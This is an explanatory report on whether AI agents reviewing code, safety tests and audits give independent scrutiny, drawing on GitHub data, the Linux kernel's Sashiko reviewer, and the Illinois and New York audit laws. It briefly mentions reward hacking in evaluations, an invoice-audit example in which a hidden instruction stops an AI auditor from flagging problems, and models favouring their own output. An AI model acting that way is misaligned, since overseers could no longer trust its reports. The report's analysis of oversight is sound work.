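# Does review by AI agents count as independent scrutiny in safety governance?

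## What does a claim of independent review promise?

Independent review is the examination of work by someone other than its author, so that people who rely on the work don't have to take the author's word for it. Accountants audit company accounts, for example, and programmers read one another's code. AI safety governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, relies heavily on review because outsiders rarely see how a developer builds and tests a model. Developers, standards bodies and open software projects therefore describe their work as "independently reviewed" or "vetted by the community". The reviewers were long all people, but some are now AI agents, so readers can no longer tell from these phrases alone what kind of scrutiny the work received.

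An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions itself, such as running code, posting a review or submitting a comment to a public body. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) adopts the wider definition in the international standard on AI terminology, which covers any automated entity that can sense its surroundings, react to them and pursue goals. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and can direct what it does. One operator can run many agents, each under its own account name.

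### How a review becomes an approval

Open software projects have the most explicit review procedures, and much of this review happens on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that someone who wants to change a project opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can discuss and review before it becomes part of the project. The project's maintainers have the authority to merge (accept) the change or refuse it.

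According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer can "comment" to leave feedback without taking a side, "approve" to signal that the change is ready to merge, or "request changes" to flag something the author should fix first. Anyone who can read the project can submit a review, which on a public project means practically anyone with an account. A formal approval is narrower, because it is a recorded sign-off that the project's rules require before a merge. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, administrators can require a set number of approving reviews from people with permission to change the code, or from a designated owner of the part in question. A change may therefore collect dozens of reviews when only one or two were needed to merge it.

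GitHub sells its own AI reviewer, Copilot, which usually returns a review in under 30 seconds (GitHub, *Copilot code review*). By default it leaves only a "comment" review, which does not count towards required approvals. Since September 2026 administrators have been able to let it give approvals that do count, though this setting is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Projects can also receive AI reviews that nobody asked for. In July 2026 GitHub released a code-quality product that, once a project enabled it, requested a Copilot review of every pull request. Users objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice, and GitHub (2026) reversed the default within three weeks.

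### Where safety governance relies on review

Inspect Evals is a public library of evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure what an AI model can do or how it behaves. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire presented it on behalf of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, as a repository of "community contributed" tests for safety research. A faulty test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so the library's value depends on somebody having checked the tests.

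Who does this review has changed quickly. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes the project's organised volunteer programme, in which a project manager and a peer reviewed each contributor's plan and then the draft code. Under Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, an automated check powered by a language model now provides the initial review. Contributors may use agents to write code, but a human must review and test that code before submission, and contributors must write their own replies to human reviewers. The maintainers commit to labelling their AI-generated comments. Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, the project's instructions to agents, directs a reviewing agent to go through every applicable item on a checklist and to begin each comment with "(Agent)". AI checks can block submissions to a separate register of tests that authors host elsewhere,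 though a maintainer can waive the block and an author can appeal. According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the version released in November 2026 came with a further restriction, that the project accepts pull requests only from contributors it has approved in advance.

Technical standards depend on a different kind of review. Committees write them, and their authority rests partly on consensus, which roughly means that there is no sustained opposition on any substantial issue after the committee has considered all views. Laws can draw on that authority. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large AI developers, from 2028, to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Regulators hold public consultations, where they publish a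 draft rule and invite anyone to comment before they settle the text.

Audits of AI developers are the newest form of independent review. Illinois became the first US state to require them when its governor signed an AI safety law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, developers that build the most computationally intensive models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must retain a third party each year to audit their compliance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publicity alone is not enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, and because companies that check "their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. It proposes that auditors with deep access to non-public information verify developers' safety claims.

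### Fault-finding, independence and agreement

Across these settings, a claim of review can promise three different things. The first is fault-finding, meaning that someone competent looked for what was wrong. The second is independence, meaning that the reviewer did not share the author's interests or errors. The third is agreement, meaning that the people affected had a say and broadly agreed. People ordinarily don't distinguish between these promises. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, ask under a single heading for auditors who are free from commercial or political influence and who also have deep expertise. This combines independence with fault-finding, though an auditor could easily offer one without the other.

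Engineers routinely look for faults in systems they are not independent of. In July 2026 UK AISI published an account of its own engineers using advanced AI models to search the institute's research platform for misconfigurations. People who know a system well are often best placed to find its weak points, and such exercises are worth doing. But because the staff were examining their own institute's platform, the exercise cannot replace an outside check. It was also not designed to establish whether the platform's users agree with how it works.

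New York City is the opposite case. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an auditor is not independent if they work for the employer or the tool's vendor, took part in using, developing or distributing the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. Auditors need no approval. The law doesn't require expertise either, as JD Supra's trade article *NYC Local Law 144* points out, so in principle a person with no training in statistics could qualify as independent and miss the bias the audit is meant to find.

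The same law also shows that affected groups can have a say in a scheme that then works badly. The department proposed rules in September 2022 and heard from employers, employment agencies, law firms, developers of the tools and advocacy organisations. According to NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), issues they raised led to a second draft that December, which clarified, among other things, that an independent auditor may not be employed by the employer or have a financial interest in it. Most of these commenters had a stake in the rules, and consultations are meant to hear from such people. Yet *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners working within the New York regime, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The notice is also better evidence that commenters had a say than that they agreed,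 because a commenter whose point changed the draft may still have disliked the result.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale at Inspect Evals, which asked its users for feedback in September 2025 and heard from six staff of UK AISI and two from its American counterpart. The project's funding page, Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, reports that they did not trust the tests enough to use them without their own checks. Some errors made a test crash, but others gave no visible sign, such as badly configured tools or undetected reward hacking, in which a model earns its score through a loophole instead of doing the task. Eight people who chose to answer are a small sample, but they used this kind of test professionally, and they still had to look for faults themselves despite the project's community of contributors.

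### Independence from what?

A reviewer can be independent of an author in some respects but not others. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish three such respects, which they call "principal", "substrate" and "evidence", and grade an audit on each.

Independence of control means that the party whose work is under review neither directs nor pays the reviewer. Independence of components means that the reviewer does not share the model, training data or tools whose faults it would have to notice. Independence of evidence means that the party under review could not have made undetected changes to the records the reviewer relies on.

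Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the difference with a company whose AI agent matches invoices against orders and flags anything odd. The company's internal audit team runs a second agent, on the same family of models, to repeat the matching from stored logs. If an instruction hidden in a supplier's note stops the first agent from raising a flag, it will tend to work on the second agent too, even if an outside firm runs it, because the two agents share the weakness. If an employee has instead rewritten the logs, even a second agent on a completely different model would read the false record and find it in order. The only problem of control here is that the audit team reports to the same company as the people it audits.

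Control is the part that existing rules handle best. On GitHub, for example, a person who asks Copilot to create a pull request may approve the result, but that approval does not count towards the required number, so someone else has to approve it too. Professional codes for auditors are far more detailed, and they define independence almost wholly in terms of people and money. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, IESBA (2025), asks for independence of mind, which means that nothing compromises the accountant's judgment, and independence in appearance, which means that the accountant avoids circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt their independence of mind. It lists five threats to independence: having a financial interest in the outcome, reviewing one's own or one's firm's earlier work, acting as an advocate for the client, being too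 familiar with the client, and being intimidated.

This makes sense because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, but an outsider can inspect a shareholding, an employment contract or a family tie, and a firm can end the relationship or decline the job. The codes also grew up around human auditors, who are typically tempted to keep quiet about faults they see. The accountants' code treats competence as a separate duty, as does the Illinois Act. The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and a separate clause requires demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. Even on control, the Illinois arrangement is a compromise, because the developer pays the auditor and the Act forbids only payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues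 want the field to urgently explore other ways of paying auditors.

An AI reviewer has no shares or career to protect, though its operator may have both. It typically fails by overlooking a fault for the same reason the author did. The closest provision in the accountants' code, the self-review threat, concerns earlier work by the accountant or someone in the same firm, so it does not cover two unconnected companies that rent the same model from the same vendor. The general part of the code also warns against undue reliance on technology and against automation bias (the habit of favouring a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it). Both warnings concern how a person treats a tool, not whether the tool shares blind spots with the thing it examines. The New York and Illinois definitions of independence have the same gap. Illinois gives auditors access to the materials they reasonably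 need, but it does not require a developer's records to be tamper-evident.

Human reviewers share blind spots too. In a classic experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. But those programmers made their common errors separately, whereas reviewers built on one model share components from the start.

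In a model by Ghanem and Al-Bander, an outside firm that uses the same model family as the AI it audits is less likely than an internal team to report faults the AI has missed, even though the firm is more independent in its people and money. The model multiplies an auditor's chance of catching such a fault by its chance of then reporting it, using assumed rather than measured inputs. The outside firm reports 90% of what it catches, but it catches only 9.9% of these faults because nine in ten misses are assumed to be shared. It therefore reports about 9% of them. The internal team reports only 60% of what it catches, but it uses other vendors' models together with a fixed, rule-based checker and catches 85.9%. It therefore reports about 52%, or about 31% on a less generous assumption about its tools. The direction of the difference is more informative than its size, since nobody can yet estimate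 the rates of shared error behind these figures.

### The 40-reviewer example

In a hypothetical case, a project that publishes safety tests for AI models announces that its new release was "reviewed by 40 contributors with no outstanding objection". Three of the 40 are people with no connection to one another. The other 37 are AI agents that two operators run on related models. The announcement is literally true, since 40 accounts submitted reviews and no objection remains open.

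Whether the project kept the promise of fault-finding depends largely on what the agents looked for and whether agents of this kind notice the faults that matter in a safety test. Thirty-seven thorough readings by software may well have found more faults than three hurried readings by people. To judge independence, a reader would need to know who the two operators are, whether either has a stake in the release, and whether the tests' authors used the same models to write them. "No outstanding objection" sounds like agreement, but it would be equally true if everyone affected had studied the release and accepted it or if hardly anyone outside the project had heard of it. The number of reviewers is also open to dispute, because the same reviews can be counted as coming from 40 accounts, from five parties who decided to take part, or from three people who gave their own judgment.

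## How much of the review in open projects is done by AI?

GitHub makes the comments on every public pull request visible, so researchers can count reviews across thousands of projects, but their results vary widely. In one group of projects, AI agents take part in nine out of ten reviews. In a much larger set of agent-written pull requests, fewer than one in ten have a recognisable AI review. Much of the difference comes from which projects the researchers chose and how they identified agents.

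### The first review bots

Automated accounts, or bots, took part in code review well before language models did. The early bots followed fixed rules, for instance to run a project's tests and post the result. In *A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots*, Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues (2020) reexamine 188,000 pull requests from an earlier study and report that bots wrote 20% of the comments and accepted or rejected a quarter of the pull requests.

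Even simple bots seem to have changed how people handled pull requests. *Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,194 projects in the year before and the year after they adopted a bot that reports test coverage, meaning how much of the code the project's tests run. After adoption, projects merged more pull requests and rejected fewer, and over the following months people wrote fewer comments on the ones they merged. Developers said the bot's reports made maintainers more confident about merging. Every project in the study had adopted a bot, so other changes over the same two years may account for part of the effect.

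Early methods for telling bots from people relied on names and repetition. *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code* (Dey, Mousavi et al., 2020) presents BIMAN, a tool that examines an account's commits (saved sets of changes to the code). It checks whether the author's name contains "bot", whether the commit messages follow a template, and which files and projects the account changes. The median bot in the data had made two commits and the median person four, although the researchers had expected bots to stand out for their high activity.

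Golzadeh and colleagues instead read the comments of some 5,000 accounts, labelled 527 as bots, and trained a program called BoDeGHa to recognise bots by how often their comments repeat a pattern. They left out 78 accounts because a person and an automated tool had both written comments under the same name. Such shared accounts were a small problem in 2020 but are a much bigger one now, because people often run AI agents under their own accounts. An agent can also write a fresh comment each time instead of repeating a pattern.

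### How researchers recognise AI agents now

Current studies identify AI activity mostly by looking for signatures. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, accept two kinds of evidence. One is text that a product adds to its own work, such as the line Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, appends to a commit to name Claude as co-author. The other is an account that only the vendor controls, such as the one the reviewing tool CodeRabbit posts from. A branch name (the name of the separate line of work that holds a proposed change) is not enough on its own, since users can choose it freely. Their rules excluded 38% of 4.56 million candidate pull requests, nearly always because the branch name was the only clue.

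This method misses a good deal because some agents leave no signature, users can delete one, and a project may lose it when combining several commits into one. A separate study, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), examined AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that many of these studies use. It found that at least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human disclosed an agent's help in their own text. That figure does not include undisclosed help.

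Counts of AI activity are therefore lower bounds. The undercount is smaller for reviews than for authorship, because the main reviewing products post from their vendors' accounts. Percentages, however, could be too high or too low, because any agent-written pull requests that researchers miss are absent from both the total and the number with an AI review.

### Who reviews the changes that agents write

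In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the AIDev dataset, all from projects with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity). Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 with a review, 58.8% were reviewed by AI alone, 31.1% by both AI and people, and 10.1% by people alone. People therefore took part in reviewing about 41% of the reviewed pull requests, or about 16% of the full set.

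Some of that 16% involved little human judgment. Duma and colleagues sorted the human comments by their wording and found that 28.4% only steered an agent, for example by telling it to fix a failing test. Another 7.1% were commands to other automated tools. They counted the rest as human review, including remarks as short as "thanks" or "lgtm" (looks good to me). The sorting seems reliable, since it matched the researchers' own reading for 96.5% of the 800 comments they checked.

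There is also an error in the other direction, because Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed. A maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, and the researchers had no way to detect this. The share of pull requests that nobody looked at is therefore probably smaller than 61.4%.

In repositories (the stores that hold projects' code) where the dataset had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing nearly the same share of each, 30.1% and 30.8% respectively. But people were the only reviewers for just 8.1% of the reviewed agent-written pull requests, compared with 25.2% of the human-written ones. They were steering an agent in 25.9% of their comments on agent-written pull requests, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones.

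AI was also the only recorded reviewer for 52.9% of the human-written changes that had a review. So in these repositories, AI was commonly the only recorded reviewer, whether a human or an AI had written the code.

The repositories in this comparison also recorded a review for 71% of their agent-written pull requests, compared with about a quarter in the remaining repositories. The overall figures also depend heavily on one product. In an almost identical selection from AIDev, Ghaleb found that 65% of the agent-written pull requests came from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so the 61.4% partly reflects how people used Codex in 2025.

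### When one AI product reviews another

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb searched much more widely. In a log of public GitHub activity from January 2024 to April 2026, they found 2.83 million agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641, or 8.8%, had at least one AI review. The share in Duma and colleagues' sample is about 35%. They looked only at projects with some following, which probably explains much of the gap. The number of agent-written pull requests with an AI review grew from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

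Most of the AI review was done by the same product that wrote the change. This happened in 208,145 pull requests, while a different product reviewed the change in 45,269, and 4,773 received both kinds of review. Copilot's reviews of its own changes make up four-fifths of the same-product group. Changes by Claude Code and by Cursor, another coding agent, got nearly all their AI reviews from other companies' products.

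For independence of components, however, the underlying model matters more than the product. Two products can run on the same model, one product can offer several models, and public records rarely show which model was used. So a different model did not necessarily review the 45,269 pull requests. People may also have reviewed any of the 248,641, since Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected only AI reviews.

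The median time from the opening of a pull request to its first AI review was 4.7 minutes when the product was reviewing its own work and 1.2 minutes when it was reviewing another's. Copilot, which has a median of 17.7 minutes, dominates the same-product group, and faster reviewers are more common in the other, so the difference doesn't show that products take more care over their own changes. About two-thirds of the same-product reviews also lacked the timestamps needed to calculate the delay.

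*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers five repositories in which 89% of agent-written pull requests, almost all by the coding agent Devin, received a review or comment from an account other than the author's, compared with 95% of human-written ones. Some of those other accounts may have been bots, but the contrast with Duma and colleagues' 39% is a good reason not to apply a GitHub-wide average to any particular project.

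### AI's share of all review

The figures so far mostly concern changes that agents wrote. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests regardless of author. It followed 207 projects from before their first AI reviewer, through a period with simpler language-model reviewers, to the period after agents arrived. In this last period, agents took part in an average of 36% of pull requests in projects that had adopted AI gradually, 76% in projects that had made little use of the simpler reviewers but took up agents quickly, and 93% in projects that had relied heavily on AI reviewers from the start.

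Zhong and colleagues began with 2,490 active projects and kept only those with more than 400 reviewed pull requests in each of the three periods, which excluded any project that never used an AI reviewer. Their results therefore show how far AI review can spread once a project adopts it, but not how many projects have adopted it.

AI agents that took part in a review often did most of the inspection. When an agent opened the review or several agents joined it, the agents usually posted a summary of the change, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change.

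AI review may not reduce maintainers' work. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 maintainers who began to use Copilot's reviewer with others who had not. The adopters then handled about 14% more review comments per pull request and about 10% more pull requests. Maintainers chose whether to adopt the tool, so the comparison can't fully separate its effect from other changes in their projects. Still, the result differs from that of Wessel and colleagues, who found that people commented less after projects adopted coverage bots.

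By contrast, AI did replace some human review at the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). The share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. These figures are a weak guide to open projects because they come from a single private firm, where managers can change the review process for everyone at once.

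### Reviewed, but by whom?

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) measures separately whether a change was reviewed at all and whether anyone other than its author reviewed it. The paper mainly analyzes what practitioners write about code review, but it begins with data from 2,860 GitHub repositories that contain both agent-written and human-written pull requests.

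The trend on the first question, which they call coverage, is encouraging. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged had no human review. By February 2026 this had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones. Duma and colleagues' figures may therefore understate how often people now check agents' work. However, they also included changes that projects never merged, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

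Independence looks worse. The breakdown below covers merged pull requests, averaged over projects and the whole period. For an agent-written change, "the author" is the person who had the agent write it.

| People who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
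| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The first row is higher than the February figures because it weights small and large projects equally and includes the early months.

By this count, someone besides the author took part for about 25% of agent-written changes and 48% of human-written ones. But the result depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the person who asked for the change counts as someone else taking part, and the figure for agent-written changes rises to about 65%, well above the one for human-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues regard both readings as defensible.

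Which figure to use depends on what a project is claiming. A person who checks their own agent's code may well find its faults, so the higher figure is relevant to fault-finding. But that person directed the agent and usually wants the change accepted, so they lack independence of control. The 25% figure is therefore the better guide for a claim of independent review.

The trend seems less favourable in projects that build AI, which are particularly relevant to safety. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks open-source projects in AI research and development, and counts only formal reviews by a person other than the author. In a fixed panel of active repositories, the share of pull requests with such a review fell to a quarterly median of 40%, while traceable AI use rose from zero to 17% of pull requests. Agent-written changes were typically about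 8 percentage points less likely to get such a review. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few people who submit a lot of agent-written code.

### What a review count can show

A review count shows which accounts commented on a change and when, but it is much weaker evidence of how closely anyone looked. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code, across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The agents' changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same period. The rise in approval followed each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar date, which suggests that improvement in the agents does not explain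 it. Reviewers probably checked the agents' code less closely as they grew used to it, but a review count gives their early and late reviews equal weight.

A count also can't show whether AI reviewers find the faults that matter. Unless it separates comments from approvals, it can't show whether anyone formally approved the change either.

In the 40-reviewer example, GitHub would record 40 account names, their comments and the time of each comment. If the 37 agents used ordinary accounts and left no signature in their comments, a researcher who relied on signatures would count them as people. If they left signatures, the researcher could tell which products had written the reviews, but not that only two operators were running the agents.

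## Do AI reviewers find the faults that matter?

An AI review can be useful even if nobody knows who runs the agent, because a bug report is right or wrong whoever sends it. Fault-finding is therefore the part of independent scrutiny that AI agents seem best placed to provide. The evidence is strongest for bugs in code, where later events often show whether a reviewer was right. It is much weaker for faults in research design, where even experts often disagree.

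### Bugs that human reviewers missed

The most impressive published result comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Developers propose changes, called patches, by email, and the maintainers of each part of the kernel review them. According to *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026), thousands of patches arrive each week, and the main bottleneck is human capacity to review them.

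*Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, published by Google engineer Gushchin in March 2026, announced an AI system that reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others. The system's documentation, the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, describes eleven stages. In the first seven, the system examines a patch from different angles, such as security or memory handling. It then merges duplicate concerns, drops those that the code contradicts, checks the rest and writes a report.

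Sashiko's developers tested whether it could find bugs that human reviewers had let through. Kernel programmers who fix a bug usually add a line beginning "Fixes:" that names the earlier change that caused it. The developers took the 1,000 most recent fixes with such a line and had Sashiko review the original changes. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, it found 53.6% of the bugs, according to the project's Sashiko package page. A couple of months earlier the rate had been in the low 30s. Gushchin credits the rise to better models, instructions and review procedure.

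This is good evidence that AI review can catch many real bugs that people miss. The developers did not filter out hard cases, and some of the bugs, such as certain performance problems, are nearly impossible to spot by reading the code. However, Sashiko's detection rate could be lower on new patches if the developers refined its instructions on these same bugs.

The test can't show that Sashiko is better than human reviewers, because it includes only bugs that people missed. When a human reviewer catches a bug, it never enters the kernel and needs no later fix, so it can't appear in the sample. Sashiko might have missed many of those bugs. The package page suggests that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level, since people missed every bug in the test. But people score zero because of how the bugs were selected, and Sashiko would also score zero on a sample made up only of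 bugs it had missed.

There is less evidence about false alarms. The package page puts the rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most false alarms as a grey zone. Gushchin says that Sashiko is rarely completely wrong but sometimes raises too many trivial points. He asks for a collection of patches that experts have vetted as faultless, since any bug reported in them would be a false alarm. A kernel developer who replied to the announcement estimated that about half of the output was noise, but called it very useful and said it had led to several fixes. The two estimates may be compatible, because a correct but trivial remark could count as noise without being a false alarm.

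bexelbie (2026), in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, sorted Sashiko's findings by whether they concerned the patch itself, its interactions with other code, or older problems. This shows what the system comments on, but not how often it is right, which an expert would have to judge finding by finding. The same patch can also produce different findings on a second run.

Maintainers therefore still have to find out which alerts are real. *Reproducer Synthesis* presents a tool that writes a small program meant to trigger an AI-reported bug, then runs the program to see whether the kernel crashes. A crash gives the maintainer proof that doesn't depend on trusting the reviewer. But the method suits bugs that cause crashes, and a failed attempt doesn't show that the report was wrong.

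### How often developers act on AI comments

Results from ordinary projects are less favorable to AI reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations about specific lines of code in 300 GitHub projects, up to November 2025. Projects adopted 56.5% of people's suggestions for replacement code but only 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions. A suggestion counted as adopted only if it brought the line closer to the proposed code and the change survived into the merged version.

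AI agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, but projects adopted almost equal numbers, about 14,600 from agents and 14,500 from people. Among suggestions about defects, projects adopted roughly 5,500 from agents and 330 from people. The defect figures exaggerate the difference because people more often describe a problem without writing replacement code. Still, agents contributed a substantial number of accepted fixes. Overall, projects did not adopt about 73,000 of the agents' suggestions, compared with about 11,000 from people.

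A suggestion can also identify a real fault without being adopted. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect, and another 16.4% were unnecessary or raised a problem somebody had already dealt with. But in 24.0% of cases the developer fixed the problem differently, so the agent had probably noticed something worth fixing. These proportions may not hold for the suggestions that people ignored, which could be the majority, since 85% to 87% of the conversations an agent started ended with its first comment.

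The adopted AI suggestions also made code slightly more complex. Zhong and colleagues found that cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths a program can take, rose by an average of 0.044 after an AI suggestion and fell by 0.063 after a human one. AI suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines of code, and human suggestions added 0.09. These differences are small, and a fix that adds a missing check will normally add a path, so they are weak evidence that AI suggestions make code worse.

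*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from the AIDev dataset of agent-written pull requests. The researchers examined pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision from a reviewer. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. They closed 98 of the 281 without merging them. The researchers used keywords to find comments on these 98 that raised a serious matter, such as a crash, a security flaw or poor performance, and counted only those as useful. In 60.2% of the 98 pull requests, no more than 30% of the comments were useful by this measure.

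They conclude that noisy feedback contributes to abandonment, but the evidence doesn't establish this. They did not measure noise in the merged pull requests, so there is nothing to compare the 98 with. People may also spend their time on changes they already expect to merge. A lower merge rate isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw ought to prevent a merge. Also, 36 of the 98 had been reviewed by GitHub's security scanner, which relies largely on fixed rules and so isn't an AI agent in the usual sense.

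Zhong and colleagues studied 1.02 million pull requests and found that review became faster but not better. In projects that adopted AI gradually, the time to a decision per thousand lines of changed code fell by 2.5 days, from 8.5 days before AI. In projects that adopted agents quickly after little use of simpler AI reviewers, it fell by 4.5 days, from 10.4. There was no significant change in projects that had relied heavily on AI reviewers from the start.

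The study assessed review quality by looking for "review smells", which are warning signs in the process such as a missing description or a very large change. At least one appeared in 69% to 76% of reviews by people alone and in 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI, depending on the kind of review. The rate was higher with AI mainly because of one warning sign, which is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. It appeared in 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of those with agents. A tool set to review every change meets this definition automatically. The result shows that projects depend heavily on one reviewer, whose errors may recur, but it doesn't show that AI reviewers overlooked more faults.

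Most of the AI reviews in these studies date from 2025 or early 2026. Sashiko's detection rate rose quickly, so the figures on incorrect suggestions may already overstate how often current models make them. Telling useful comments from trivial ones may remain difficult for longer, because it depends partly on each project's priorities.

### Faults in the work and faults in the question

All these results concern defects in code, which a reviewer finds by comparing the code with what it is supposed to do. A reviewer who checks every line correctly can still miss a fault in what the author set out to do.

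Suppose a safety test is meant to show whether an AI model would help someone make a dangerous chemical. Either of two faults could make a dangerous model look safe. The scoring program might count a blank answer as a refusal, a mistake that a careful reader could find in the code. Or the code might be correct, but every request in the test might state its harmful purpose openly, whereas a real attacker would disguise it. To object to that, a reviewer would need to know something about how people misuse models. In the 40-reviewer example, the 37 agents could find every coding mistake, and the project could fix them all, without anyone asking whether the requests were realistic.

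Zhong and colleagues' data on review conversations suggest that people ask about the purpose of a change more often than AI agents do. More than 95% of the AI agents' opening comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. In 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code, the reviewer was trying to understand the change, for instance by asking why the author was removing a component. Such a question can reveal that a change is a mistake even if the code is well written. The difference may partly reflect how vendors set up their products, since a tool instructed to report problems will seldom ask questions.

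### Can models judge safety research?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested judgment about research more directly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, four per question, scored proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one at least two points above the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers.

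The test is small, so each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance, and the researchers could not distinguish the other models' scores from guessing.

The human figure of 77% describes unusually clear cases. Before the discussions, and without any selection for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so expert agreement on an ordinary pair of proposals would probably be much lower. The researchers had only about six minutes per proposal in the first round. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

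The models seem to have rewarded proposals for answering the question that prompted them, when the task was to judge the research as a whole. Baig and colleagues had asked both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered that question. Yet when two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that this had driven 42% of their predictions. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

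Models that perform well on other tasks may still judge proposals poorly. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score of any model was about 41%, but with so few pairs of proposals, a score somewhat below 50% may be due to chance. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% with brief reasoning and 60% at maximum effort. No other model gained from extra reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. These results date from August 2026, so they don't cover the newest models.

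Other research skills are improving quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how much computing power human experts and 20 models needed for experiments to reach the same result on a set of research problems. On this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The test covers only eight tasks, and the researchers chose the problems in advance, so it measures how well a model pursues a question, not whether it can recognize a poor one.

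Models may, however, be weaker at devising a workable approach than at choosing a question. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers published later. The models often chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals below the real papers, with the largest gap in expected success. Writing proposals is a different skill from reviewing them, and a proposal can be good even if nobody later pursues it. But the results suggest that an AI reviewer could recognise a promising topic and still misjudge whether the plan would work.

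Models may also be poor judges of their own work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks that its staff do and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is a particular problem for a reviewer, since an agent may be reviewing work by a copy of itself.

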